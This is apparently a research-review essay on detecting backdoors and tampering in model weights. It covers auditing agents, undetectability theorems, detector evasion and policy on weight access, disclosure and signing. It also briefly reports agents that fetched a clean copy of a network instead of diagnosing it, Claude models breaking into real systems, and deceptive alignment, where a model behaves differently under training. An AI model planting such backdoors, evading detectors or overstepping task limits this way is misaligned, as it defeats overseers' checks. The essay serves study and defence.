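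In the radiotherapy study, Nusrat and Nusrat also found that testing was a better way to detect flaws than reading the weights. With up to 150 test requests and no access to the weights, Opus found five of the six kinds of planted flaw in two to three minutes per network, while reading the weights often took tens of minutes. Comparing all 21 networks in the main test with the written rules took 0.4 seconds and caught every flawed one, but few language models have a complete set of rules to test against. Reading the weights did help with repairs. Opus typically fixed a network by changing three numbers, while retraining changed nearly all of them.

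Simple statistics on the weights found most of the flaws that Opus found, much as Bulut's rule did nearly as well as Astra. But the researchers chose these statistics knowing which flaws they had planted, whereas Opus had to work out what to look for. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would also have to work this out, and an agent's ability to do so may be the best reason to use one.

An auditor who runs the model can also have access to more evidence, such as its training data. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes agents for companies that let customers fine-tune a model online. The agents read the customer's training data, use it to choose questions, and ask the model those questions before and after training. They caught about half of the harmful fine-tuning jobs at a 1% false positive rate. According to Bulut, the 1% comes from repeated audits of only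 five harmless jobs, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often the agents would wrongly accuse a new customer.

A third option is to use the weights to decide what to watch for while the model runs. *Watch the Weights* finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, then checks whether the model's activations line up with them during use. On models whose backdoor switches off their safety training, this stopped up to 100% of attacks with a false positive rate below 1.2%. The monitor doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, because it responds when the trigger takes effect. However, it only protects users who keep it running, and it needs the original model for comparison. False alarms also add up with use. At a false positive rate of 1%, a service with 10,000 ordinary requests a day would get about 100 of them.

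### Attackers who know the detector

Almost all of these detectors were tested against attackers who weren't trying to evade them. Bulut planted backdoors by standard data poisoning and says the results don't apply to an attacker who knows the method. Dabholkar and colleagues did not ask their agents to hide the edits from an inspector. Zeng and colleagues designed their detector around the edits their own attack makes. Kabra and colleagues included some backdoors built to evade detection, but only in networks with about 2,000 weights.

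This matters more for backdoors than for accidental faults, which don't change in response to a detector. If large hubs adopted one of these methods, attackers would learn about it, and the detection rates measured so far might not last. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* gives the same warning about its own agents, which already miss half of the harmful fine-tuning jobs. Proofs also show that some backdoors can escape any efficient inspection.

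Informed attackers would mainly make a pass less reliable. Suppose they cut the detection rate of Bulut's reviewer from 85% to a hypothetical 20%, while its false positive rate stayed the same. For the company that starts with a 10% suspicion, a flag would still be fairly good evidence of tampering, raising the suspicion to about 50%. But a pass, which now lowers the suspicion to 1.7%, would lower it only to about 8%.

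## Theoretical limits on finding hidden behaviour

For some backdoors, researchers have proved that no practical test can do better than guessing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such proofs. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing a few details. Testing the model on past applications doesn't reveal the backdoor, because applications altered in this way practically never occur by chance.

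### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of training. An honest procedure produces a model *h*, while a dishonest one produces a model *h′* and a key. The backdoor is *undetectable* if, for every efficient test T, the difference

|P(T flags *h′*) − P(T flags *h*)|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any such power. The two probabilities are the detection rate and the false positive rate, so a test that wrongly flags 2% of clean models would catch only about 2% of the backdoored ones.

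A dishonest trainer can put a backdoor into a classifier made by any training procedure so that testers with black-box access can't detect it. This result assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography needs them. Someone who reads the weights might notice signs of a backdoor, but without the key, even that person couldn't efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

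The result for testers who see the weights is much narrower. It covers two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, in which the first layer is set by random numbers and only the output is trained. For one kind, called random Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, an assumption often used in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Under this assumption, a tester with all the weights and training data can't do better than guessing whether the network has a backdoor. The trainer needs to control only the random numbers, so a client who checked every other step of the training would miss the backdoor. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with ordinary numerical software and detected no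 difference from clean models in their tests.

However, this backdoor may be of little use to its owner. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that work better than the ones the key provides.

Their own theorem covers deep networks and holds even against testers with unlimited computing power. It requires a fixed random first layer that compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, no test's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than about √(*m*/*n*). With the key, the trainer gets pairs of different inputs that the network treats as almost identical. Such pairs could make a security system miss something it should catch.

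Clean networks of this type also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them efficiently. A tester with unlimited computing power could find them by trying every input, but still wouldn't know whether the trainer had planted one, because the backdoor consists of what the trainer knows, and that knowledge isn't in the weights.

Two other extensions come closer to the models people use. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) cover any neural network whose developer obfuscates it before release, which makes its workings unreadable without changing what it does. They extend the result to language models under a further assumption, and call their constructions purely theoretical.

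*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers standard image classifiers that someone else has already trained. Across three existing detectors, the detection rate exceeded the false positive rate by an average of only 0.12. But the paper's proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise in some weights, not with the original itself. If honest suppliers rarely add such noise, an auditor might therefore treat it as suspicious.

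| Result | What the tester sees | Models covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Inputs and outputs | Classifiers from any training procedure | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Weights and training data | Two kinds of network with one random hidden layer | Lattice or planted-structure problems are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weights | Networks that the developer obfuscates | A strong form of obfuscation exists |
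| Choudhary and colleagues | Weights | Pretrained image classifiers, compared with a noisy copy | Finding a sparse pattern in random data is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights, with unlimited computing power | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None for undetectability, lattice problems for the owner's advantage |

### Defences that provably work

A defender has a better chance if the task is to judge one input instead of a whole model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define this task as a game:

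1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and a function *f* from a known class.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks another function from the class, *g*, which gives a different answer from *f* on the trigger but disagrees with *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *g* with the trigger, and has to say which.

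The trigger has to be chosen at random, because if the attacker could choose it, the original and altered functions would play symmetrical roles and defence would be impossible.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*V*ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor and *V* is the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Defence works when ε is much smaller than 1/*V*. If *V* is 1,000, for instance, *g* must differ from *f* on far fewer than one input in 1,000. The defender uses samples to learn how the function normally behaves, predicts its answer on the suspicious input, and takes a majority vote over many such predictions. If the function's actual answer differs from the vote, the input is probably the trigger.

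This general method takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. Defence can also be easier than learning. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to look inside the model and check how deep in the tree the input ends up, because random inputs rarely reach a very deep branch. However, if one-way functions and the strong form of obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general circuits of polynomial size.

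Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers modulo *n* but gets a random 15% of inputs wrong. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it to add the two answers. Three calls, each with a 15% error rate, give the right result at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of *u* and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, although the user never learns which inputs were bad.

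Their theorems apply the same principle to suspect models, using only inputs and outputs. They require the correct answers to be close to a function with a suitable structure, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The team also shows that no such method can beat retraining from scratch on every task. For language models, nobody knows a general way to work out the right answer to a prompt from the answers to other, random prompts.

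Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest two further defences. One is to average a model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. This works if the alterations are larger than the trigger, but a trainer who knows the size of the alterations can use a larger trigger. The other is to require the trainer to prove that the training followed the agreed procedure with properly random numbers. This suits a client who only rents computing power, but not one who also relies on the supplier's expertise.

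### What follows for large language models

None of these theorems settles whether an ordinary large language model can hide a backdoor from someone who reads its weights. The black-box theorem is about classifiers, but it gives good reason to doubt that outside testing could certify a model from an untrusted supplier. Similarly, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, filters outside a language model can't efficiently catch every harmful prompt or output.

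The white-box theorems depend on features that ordinary language models lack, such as a fixed random layer or deliberate obfuscation. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor for modern networks that evaded the weight-based defences tested against it, but the paper does not prove full white-box undetectability. Such a proof would probably need a mathematical description of what trained weights look like, which nobody has. Without one, it is also hard to prove that inspection will work.

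Defenders are better placed against backdoors that come only from poisoned training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who convey the trigger rule to the model only through the labels on training examples. If training can teach the model the rule, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the model cannot learn it either, and the attack fails.

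Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction accuracy rose together when the secret rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was as hard as a cryptographic problem. But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and an auditor facing an unknown trigger has none. The theorem also doesn't cover direct edits to the weights, which Lazarus and the agents' attacks use.

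These proofs concern deliberate attackers, so they don't show that accidental faults are equally hard to find. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well when it detects signs of training and badly otherwise. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic obfuscation in their proof, but might produce a model that is hard to interpret in a looser sense. A developer could also examine the whole training process, which might be enough to find the trigger.

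### One flaw or all of them

A common argument holds that search favours attackers even when every flaw is possible to find, because an attacker needs one flaw and an auditor needs all of them. Suppose that a model has 10 flaws and that one search finds each with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The auditor's chance of finding all of them is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

and the attacker's chance of finding at least one is

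1 − 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.9999999

If the auditor runs *k* independent searches, the chance of finding everything becomes (1 − 0.2ᵏ)¹⁰, which is 0.92 for three searches. The number of searches needed grows slowly with the number of flaws. With 100 flaws, three searches find everything 45% of the time, and five find everything 97% of the time.

Real searches often share blind spots, though. If the auditor's tools can't detect a tenth of flaws and find each of the others with probability 0.89, one search still finds 80% on average. Three searches would then find all ten flaws only 34% of the time, and more searches couldn't raise this above 35%. The radiotherapy audits by Nusrat and Nusrat suggest a shared blind spot, because the only flaws that Claude Opus 5.5 missed were hidden triggers. Repeating the same audit might not find them either.

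Misses can also be correlated across flaws. In the extreme case, a search finds all ten flaws with probability 0.8 and otherwise finds none. The auditor and the attacker then both succeed 80% of the time, so the asymmetry between them disappears.

A real auditor also doesn't know that there are ten flaws. Comparing two independent searches can help estimate the total. If each finds 8 flaws and about 6.4 of these overlap on average, the estimate is 8 × 8 / 6.4 = 10. But if both searches miss the same two flaws, the estimate is 8 and the auditor wrongly concludes that none are left.

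### Who searches first

The attacker needs a flaw that still works, so the order of events matters. If *s* is the chance that a flaw survives the audit and repair, and *a* is the chance that the attacker then finds it, the attacker's chance of finding at least one working flaw among ten is

1 − (1 − *s·a*)¹⁰

All the numbers below are invented. The attacker searches once and finds each remaining flaw with probability 0.8, except where the table gives a different condition.

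| What happens before the attacker searches | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Over 99.9% |
| The auditor searches once and repairs what it finds | 83% |
| The auditor searches three times and repairs what it finds | 6% |
| Three searches, but one repair in ten fails | 59% |
| Three searches, but a tenth of flaws are invisible to the auditor's tools | 57% |
| Three searches, with a tenth of flaws invisible to both sides' tools | 1% |
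| Three searches and perfect repairs, with closed weights that cut the attacker's chance per flaw to 0.1 | 0.8% |

An auditor who searches first and can repair the model removes most of the attacker's advantage, but much of it returns if the repairs are poor. Weight-editing experiments give mixed evidence on how good repairs would be. Opus repaired all 16 radiotherapy networks whose flaw it had diagnosed, but agents often failed on the larger networks in Bench the Weights.

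An auditor's blind spots matter most when the attacker doesn't share them. If both use the same public tools, they tend to miss the same flaws. An attacker with a newer tool is much more likely to find flaws the auditor missed.

Keeping weights closed mainly delays attackers. With no audit, an attacker with a 10% chance of finding each flaw still has a 65% chance of finding at least one of ten. If the attacker can keep trying, and the tries are independent, the chance of finding any particular flaw rises to 88% after 20 tries.

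If searches are equally good and flaws are independent, finding one flaw is easier than finding all of them. This favours whoever needs only one, and that isn't always the attacker. An auditor deciding whether to reject a model may need only one serious flaw. Someone who plants a backdoor has to get it past every check, and if ten independent checks each catch it 30% of the time, it would get past all ten only about 3% of the time.

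The undetectability theorems set another mathematical limit. Where they apply, no number of efficient searches improves an auditor's chance of identifying a backdoored model. The trainer has the advantage of knowing about the backdoor from the start, because nobody else has access to the model that early. An outside attacker might not find the backdoor either.

The rest of the asymmetry depends on who gets access first and who can change the model. The same ten flaws can give an attacker near-certain success or less than a 1% chance of it, depending on the case. A developer that keeps its weights closed can search for flaws and repair them before anyone else has the weights, and access rules could give other defenders a similar head start. Once the weights are public, a repair protects only the people who install the new version.

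## Options for governing access to weights and search tools

Who gets to search a model first depends on who has access to its internals. At the end of 2026, developers of closed models still mostly decide for themselves who gets that access.

### Who has access now

A developer's staff can read and change the weights of its closed models, and anyone can do the same with an open-weight model. Government testers and outside auditors usually have much less access to closed models, under agreements that the companies entered voluntarily.

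In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). But an executive order the following month gave no role to the department's existing testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Axios, *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026). The order asked the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). By August, officials had reportedly finished an outline of the framework (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies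 to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026).

In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord gained its first deadlines on 3 December but is still nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are due to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

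Casper and colleagues noted in 2024 that calls for audits often don't specify what kind of access auditors should have, and that companies had lobbied to limit it. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now asks developers of the most capable models to use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with the companies.

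Three bills in the US Congress would replace some of these voluntary arrangements with law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Who would test the models | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
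| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government must approve each advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would change outsiders' access the most, because its evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released the draft text on 2 December (Targeted News Service). Celeste Maloy, the Republican, said in a press release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office that the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. At the recent pace, both the models and the search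 tools will have changed a good deal by then.

Supporters of such laws argue that companies can set the limits of voluntary access as they choose. In September a group of safety and consumer organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, asked the Senate to require independent audits. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published their letter (ARI (2026)).

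### Wider access for auditors

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need white-box access because a limited number of questions can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. Suppose an auditor suspects a chatbot of adjusting its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples. With access to activations, the auditor can also train a probe to tell which kind of user the model is talking to. If the probe fails, the model may lack the information it would need to flatter users in this way. However, a capable model almost certainly represents a user's politics when the user mentions them, so the probe would succeed and the auditor still wouldn't know whether the model uses the information.

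Some of their other reasons are more practical. A developer that knows the black-box tests can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, a black-box auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. This matters because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter. Auditors who can fine-tune the model can also check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it.

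The experiments published since then support only part of this case. The three best tools in AuditBench were all black-box, and in CHIVE, agents that could read activations did no better than an agent with only the transcript. In Bulut's trial, comparing token probabilities caught most of the backdoored adapters, while the page about the weights caught none. An auditor who can get only one kind of access from a developer may therefore do better to ask for token probabilities and control over the raw text than for activations.

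*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. Black-box tests show how the system would behave in practice, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk than deeper access. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs deeper access.

There are good reasons to give some auditors white-box access, though they don't show that every audit needs it. One is that a model may come from a supplier nobody has reason to trust. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to notice an edit like Lazarus from outside, and the agents that caught many of those edits could inspect the weights. The negative results also come from current tools, some of them used by small agents, whereas a law on access may last for many years. Outsiders can't develop better tools for closed models without access to one.

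In their 2024 proposal, Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. This part of the proposal is less discussed but has held up better. In the first auditing game, the training data seems to have been crucial to the human teams' success. The developer's test results would also let an auditor with only a few days concentrate on what nobody has checked. But too much material can mislead auditors, as when agents with all of the training data searched the wrong part of it.

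Casper and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose what access they had and which methods they used. This would place very little burden on developers. Without this disclosure, a reader can't tell whether "no serious problems found" follows a week of chatting with the model or a month of access to its weights.

### Access without handing over the weights

Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, which would let auditors run analyses on the developer's servers without copying the weights. In one version, auditors develop their tests with full access to a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests to run on the real model.

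The hard part is deciding which results are safe to send back. At its simplest, a layer of a network multiplies an input vector *x* by a matrix of weights *W*:

*y* = *Wx*

Suppose that *x* has *n* numbers and that the auditor records *x* and *y* for *n* inputs, none of which is a combination of the others. With these vectors as the columns of two matrices *X* and *Y*, the weights follow directly:

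*W* = *YX*⁻¹

In principle, the activations from about 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words of English, would be enough to reveal the weights of a layer with 4,096 inputs. If the layer has as many outputs as inputs, that is nearly 17 million weights. An interface that returns unlimited raw activations therefore comes close to giving the weights away. But Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights would pose little risk, so a ban on sharing weights would forbid some harmless requests and allow some dangerous ones. They suggest that developers should be able to object to particular requests and have someone else decide.

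An interface could also return conclusions instead of numbers such as a probe's accuracy. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a system that would let an expert in medicine, for example, ask about a model's behaviour without knowing how networks work. The system would test hypotheses about the model's internals and explain the answer in the expert's terms. It would also carry out corrections and predict their side effects. The proposal is a research agenda, and such a system would have the weaknesses of current investigator agents. An auditor would also have to trust whoever ran it, which is a problem if that is the company under audit.

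Auditors who work on site avoid much of this, because they can use the model directly while the weights stay in the building. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. They also compare AI auditors with financial auditors, who sign confidentiality agreements and face legal limits on conflicts of interest. They argue that auditors under similar rules need not be a greater risk than employees, who may take what they know to a new job at a competitor.

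METR's six days at OpenAI show that such visits are possible, although the investigators worked mainly from text. Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would stay much longer, which would give them time to learn the developer's systems but could also make them dependent on the company's staff and reluctant to antagonise them. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, published in July, addressed a similar danger among private auditors. *Congress moves at tech pace* says it would have required the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether these auditors remained independent of the AI industry.

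The choice between public and private evaluators also depends on how many developers need to be assessed. With only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). But the institute warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as the agency that carries it out. In the framework it reviewed, CAISI had to evaluate each model before release, but a developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. White-box work would make missed deadlines more likely, since it requires specialised staff whom the developers also want to hire.

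### A head start for defenders

Besides controlling access to the model under examination, governments and developers could control who first gets the agents that do the searching. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a precedent from software security. It gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. In April the model identified thousands of flaws that the software's makers hadn't known about, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

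The June executive order extends the idea. Participating developers let government agencies review a model before other "trusted partners" get it, and the agencies help choose those partners. The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, including to rural hospitals and community banks. AI companies seem to want something similar, as company sources in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) said the companies hoped to get defensive tools to defenders more quickly.

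For tampered weights, the defenders would include public model hubs, government institutes and companies that buy fine-tuned models. A head start could be valuable because the agents improve quickly. In Bench the Weights, the share of problems that the best model solved more than doubled in ten weeks. A defender with the newer model would have a large advantage over an attacker with the older one, although a 30-day head start would cover less than half of those ten weeks. Repair scores are also only an indirect guide to how well an agent detects backdoors, and nobody has tested detection across successive models in the same way.

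Early access could also keep safety filters from interrupting legitimate audits. Anthropic's filters interrupted most of the radiotherapy audits, which were harmless, but stopped only one of the eight reported attack runs in *TrojanMaxxing*. A company that had checked who the auditors were could give them a version of the agent with looser filters.

Once found, a fault in a model is harder to fix than one in software. A software maker can usually write a fix and send it to most users. Someone who finds a backdoor in a model on a public hub may not be able to identify its maker, and agents' repairs are still unreliable. The hub can remove the file and warn people who downloaded it, but it can't change their copies. Before doing either, it would have to rule out false positives, which could far outnumber real backdoors.

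Choosing the partners is also difficult because much of the evidence on these agents comes from universities and independent researchers, whom security agencies and AI companies might leave off their list. A larger list would include them but would also increase the chance that somebody misuses the agent, since an agent that audits weights well may also be good at tampering with them. Developers could reduce that risk by giving partners access through monitored accounts instead of letting them download the agent. Defenders would still get most of the benefit, and the developer could cut off anyone who misused it.

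### Publishing methods and faults

Researchers have to decide how much to publish about the internals of models already in use. Barez and colleagues give the example of a published analysis that reveals the mechanism that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Attackers with access to the model could then design requests that don't activate that mechanism. Similarly, people who know which features a monitor tracks can look for inputs that don't activate them.

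For such cases, Barez and colleagues recommend *coordinated disclosure*, in which researchers first tell the developer about a fault and help fix it, then publish the details. They think researchers should sometimes leave out details of safety-critical mechanisms. They also advise developers to assume that attackers will learn how the safeguards work, and combine several different kinds of safeguards so that one publication can't defeat them all.

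They still oppose restricting interpretability research itself. They argue that independent checks are valuable and that advances in understanding complex systems have often helped both attackers and defenders. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* illustrates the value of independent checks. If the MIT team had kept its logs private for safety reasons, readers would probably have believed for longer that agents understood the weights better than they did.

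Secrecy might not delay attackers much either. Claude Code found the core idea behind Lazarus when a researcher asked it to, and an attacker could ask a similar agent to do the same. That is only one case, though, and turning the idea into an attack that worked on three models took much more effort. A delay of some months could still be useful if defenders used it to prepare.

Coordinated disclosure works best for closed models, because one company can repair the model for everyone who uses it. With an open-weight model, details of a flaw remain useful to attackers for as long as people keep running the faulty version, so it is more important to separate the finding from the means of exploiting it. Researchers could publish the success rates, the access an attack needs and how to detect it, but hold back working triggers, tampered weights and ready-made tools until the main model hubs have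 had time to scan the models they host.

Detectors are harder to handle, since publishing one shows attackers what to avoid. But if a hub keeps its detector secret, outsiders can't measure how often it wrongly flags an uploader. The hub could let outside reviewers test the detector under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the error rates.

Publication norms can also protect readers from false confidence. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to state how much of a model they examined and with which tools. A team that finds no deception circuit after examining only the most influential tenth of a model's connections should limit its claim to those connections.

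### Releasing the weights

A developer can shut down an online service but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Barez and colleagues point out that filters on inputs and outputs don't help much after that, because users can remove them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* raises the same concern. But most public research on tampering and auditing depends on open weights. AuditBench, Bench the Weights and the Lazarus study all used models that anyone could download.

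Because a release is permanent, it can be worth waiting for an audit even if the model is probably safe. Suppose that release brings a benefit *b* per month, that an audit takes *m* months, that it has a probability *q* of finding a serious fault, and that releasing the model with that fault would cause a loss *L*. If the developer can repair whatever the audit finds, waiting is better when

*qL* > *bm*

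With invented values of 1 for *b*, 3 for *m* and 100 for *L*, waiting is worthwhile if the audit has more than a 3% chance of finding such a fault. The argument depends heavily on *q*, which is low if serious faults are rare or if the audit is bad at finding them. A developer gains little by delaying a release for tests that would miss the faults.

Developers can also make some dangerous abilities harder to restore by filtering training data. In an experiment described by Barez and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological threats before training language models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted attempts to teach them this knowledge even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. But a model that can search the internet may still find the information there. Filtering also doesn't stop a third party from downloading the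 model, adding a backdoor and publishing the result.

Restrictions in one country may have a limited effect if developers elsewhere keep releasing similar models. CBS News reports that Chinese companies have embraced open weights, so a strict American rule could leave researchers with fewer models to study while attackers still had enough. This is a strong objection to restricting ordinary releases. It is weaker for a model that is clearly ahead of every open one, because releasing that model would give attackers something new.

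A fair rule would therefore be based on what a release adds to what people already have. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the office of Rep. Trahan, contains a narrow version of this test. It excludes risks from information a model provides if the public can already get much the same information elsewhere. But the other source can't be a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model), so a developer couldn't defend its own release by pointing to a rival's model.

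A staged release would give the developer more evidence before it publishes the weights, which can't be undone. The developer could first offer the model online, then let selected researchers study the weights on its servers, and publish them only if neither stage revealed a serious problem. Some risks would remain, but auditors would have searched the weights before attackers could.

### Signing and reviewing weights

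Microsoft's researchers argue that model weights need the same scrutiny as code. The simplest measure to borrow from software is a digital signature. The publisher runs the weight file through a *hash function*, which turns it into a short fingerprint, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. A user computes the fingerprint of the downloaded file and uses the publisher's public key to check it against the signature.

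Changing a single weight changes the file's fingerprint. If someone used Lazarus to tamper with a signed model, the model would fail the signature check even if only seven neurons had been edited, while an intact copy would always pass. No detector that examines the weights is nearly as accurate, and the check takes very little computing.

A signature shows only who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. A dishonest publisher can sign a backdoored model, and so can an honest one if an employee tampered with the weights beforehand. Companies can make such tampering harder by recording the fingerprint as soon as training ends, requiring two people to approve any later change, and checking that the model they deploy is the one they approved. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, nearly all the state and international frameworks it compares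 require security measures such as protecting weights from unauthorised access. The July text of the FRONTIER Act treats both theft and unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident". A company can report a modification only if it notices it, and fingerprints make that much more likely.

Signatures work less well on public hubs, because each compressed, merged or fine-tuned copy is a new file that the original publisher never signed. Users would need a record of each copy's *provenance*, meaning which model it came from, who changed it and how. If a copy is supposed to be a compressed version of a signed model, and the compression method always gives the same result, anyone can easily test the claim by repeating the compression and comparing the fingerprints. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat exactly, and the uploader may not want to share the training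 data.

In that case, someone has to review the change itself. A good provenance record could make this possible with Bulut's method, which needs both the original model and a description of what the update was meant to do. Hubs could require this information before labeling a model as verified. A dishonest uploader could still lie, but would have to name an original that the hub can compare with the uploaded model.

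Small publishers may find these requirements burdensome, but hubs could make them easier to meet by creating the signatures and records automatically during upload. Users may also put too much trust in a "verified" label, so hubs could state on the label exactly what they checked, for instance that the file is unchanged since upload but that nobody has tested it for backdoors.

### Permissions and records for agents

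An agent that repairs a model needs permission to change its weights, the highest level of access. This is risky even if the user has good intentions. Some agents in Bench the Weights looked for a clean copy of the network instead of diagnosing the damaged one, and Claude models in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests broke into real systems. In both cases, the wording of the task was not enough to keep the agents within its limits, and what they could do depended on what they could access.

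A cautious set-up would give the agent read access to one model and no internet connection. If the job required edits, the agent would make them on a separate copy, and a person would have to approve it before it replaced the original. The system would record every action in a log the agent couldn't alter. Barez and colleagues also call for access control and records that auditors can check, because methods precise enough to correct a false belief in a model can insert one just as precisely.

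The records should include failed experiments, as Khan and colleagues propose, but the records are useful only if somebody examines them. METR found at OpenAI that agents can produce far more material than people can read.

Barez and colleagues propose that experts review a random share of an automated system's explanations, for example 5%, without knowing which ones the automatic checks had flagged. If *k* explanations are wrong and each one has a 5% chance of review, the chance that the experts see at least one of them is

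1 − 0.95ᵏ

If an agent writes 100 wrong explanations, the chance that random review catches at least one is over 99%. The chance falls to 40% with ten wrong explanations and 5% with one. Random review is therefore good at revealing a mistake that an agent repeats throughout its work, but it would probably miss a single altered finding about a backdoor.

For this reason, Barez and colleagues add other checks. The system can produce each explanation several times with different models and send any disagreements to a person. Auditors can also plant features with known explanations, some designed to fool the system, and measure how often it explains them incorrectly. A regulator should treat an agent's finding as a hypothesis until a person or a causal test has confirmed it, and should ask for a new analysis after the developer fine-tunes the model. No one has tested these measures at the scale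 of a frontier developer.

Human approval also slows the work down. A repair attempt in Bench the Weights took at most 25 minutes in the main tests, and a person might need longer to check the result. But reading a model is much less risky than editing it, so a company could let agents examine its models freely and require approval only for permanent changes. The SAFE AI Act might make such a policy a legal requirement, since it would let CAISI require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this could in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

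Such permissions protect against accidents, careless agents and some dishonest employees. They do not stop outside attackers with open models, because nobody can enforce them on a person who runs an open-weight agent on a private computer.

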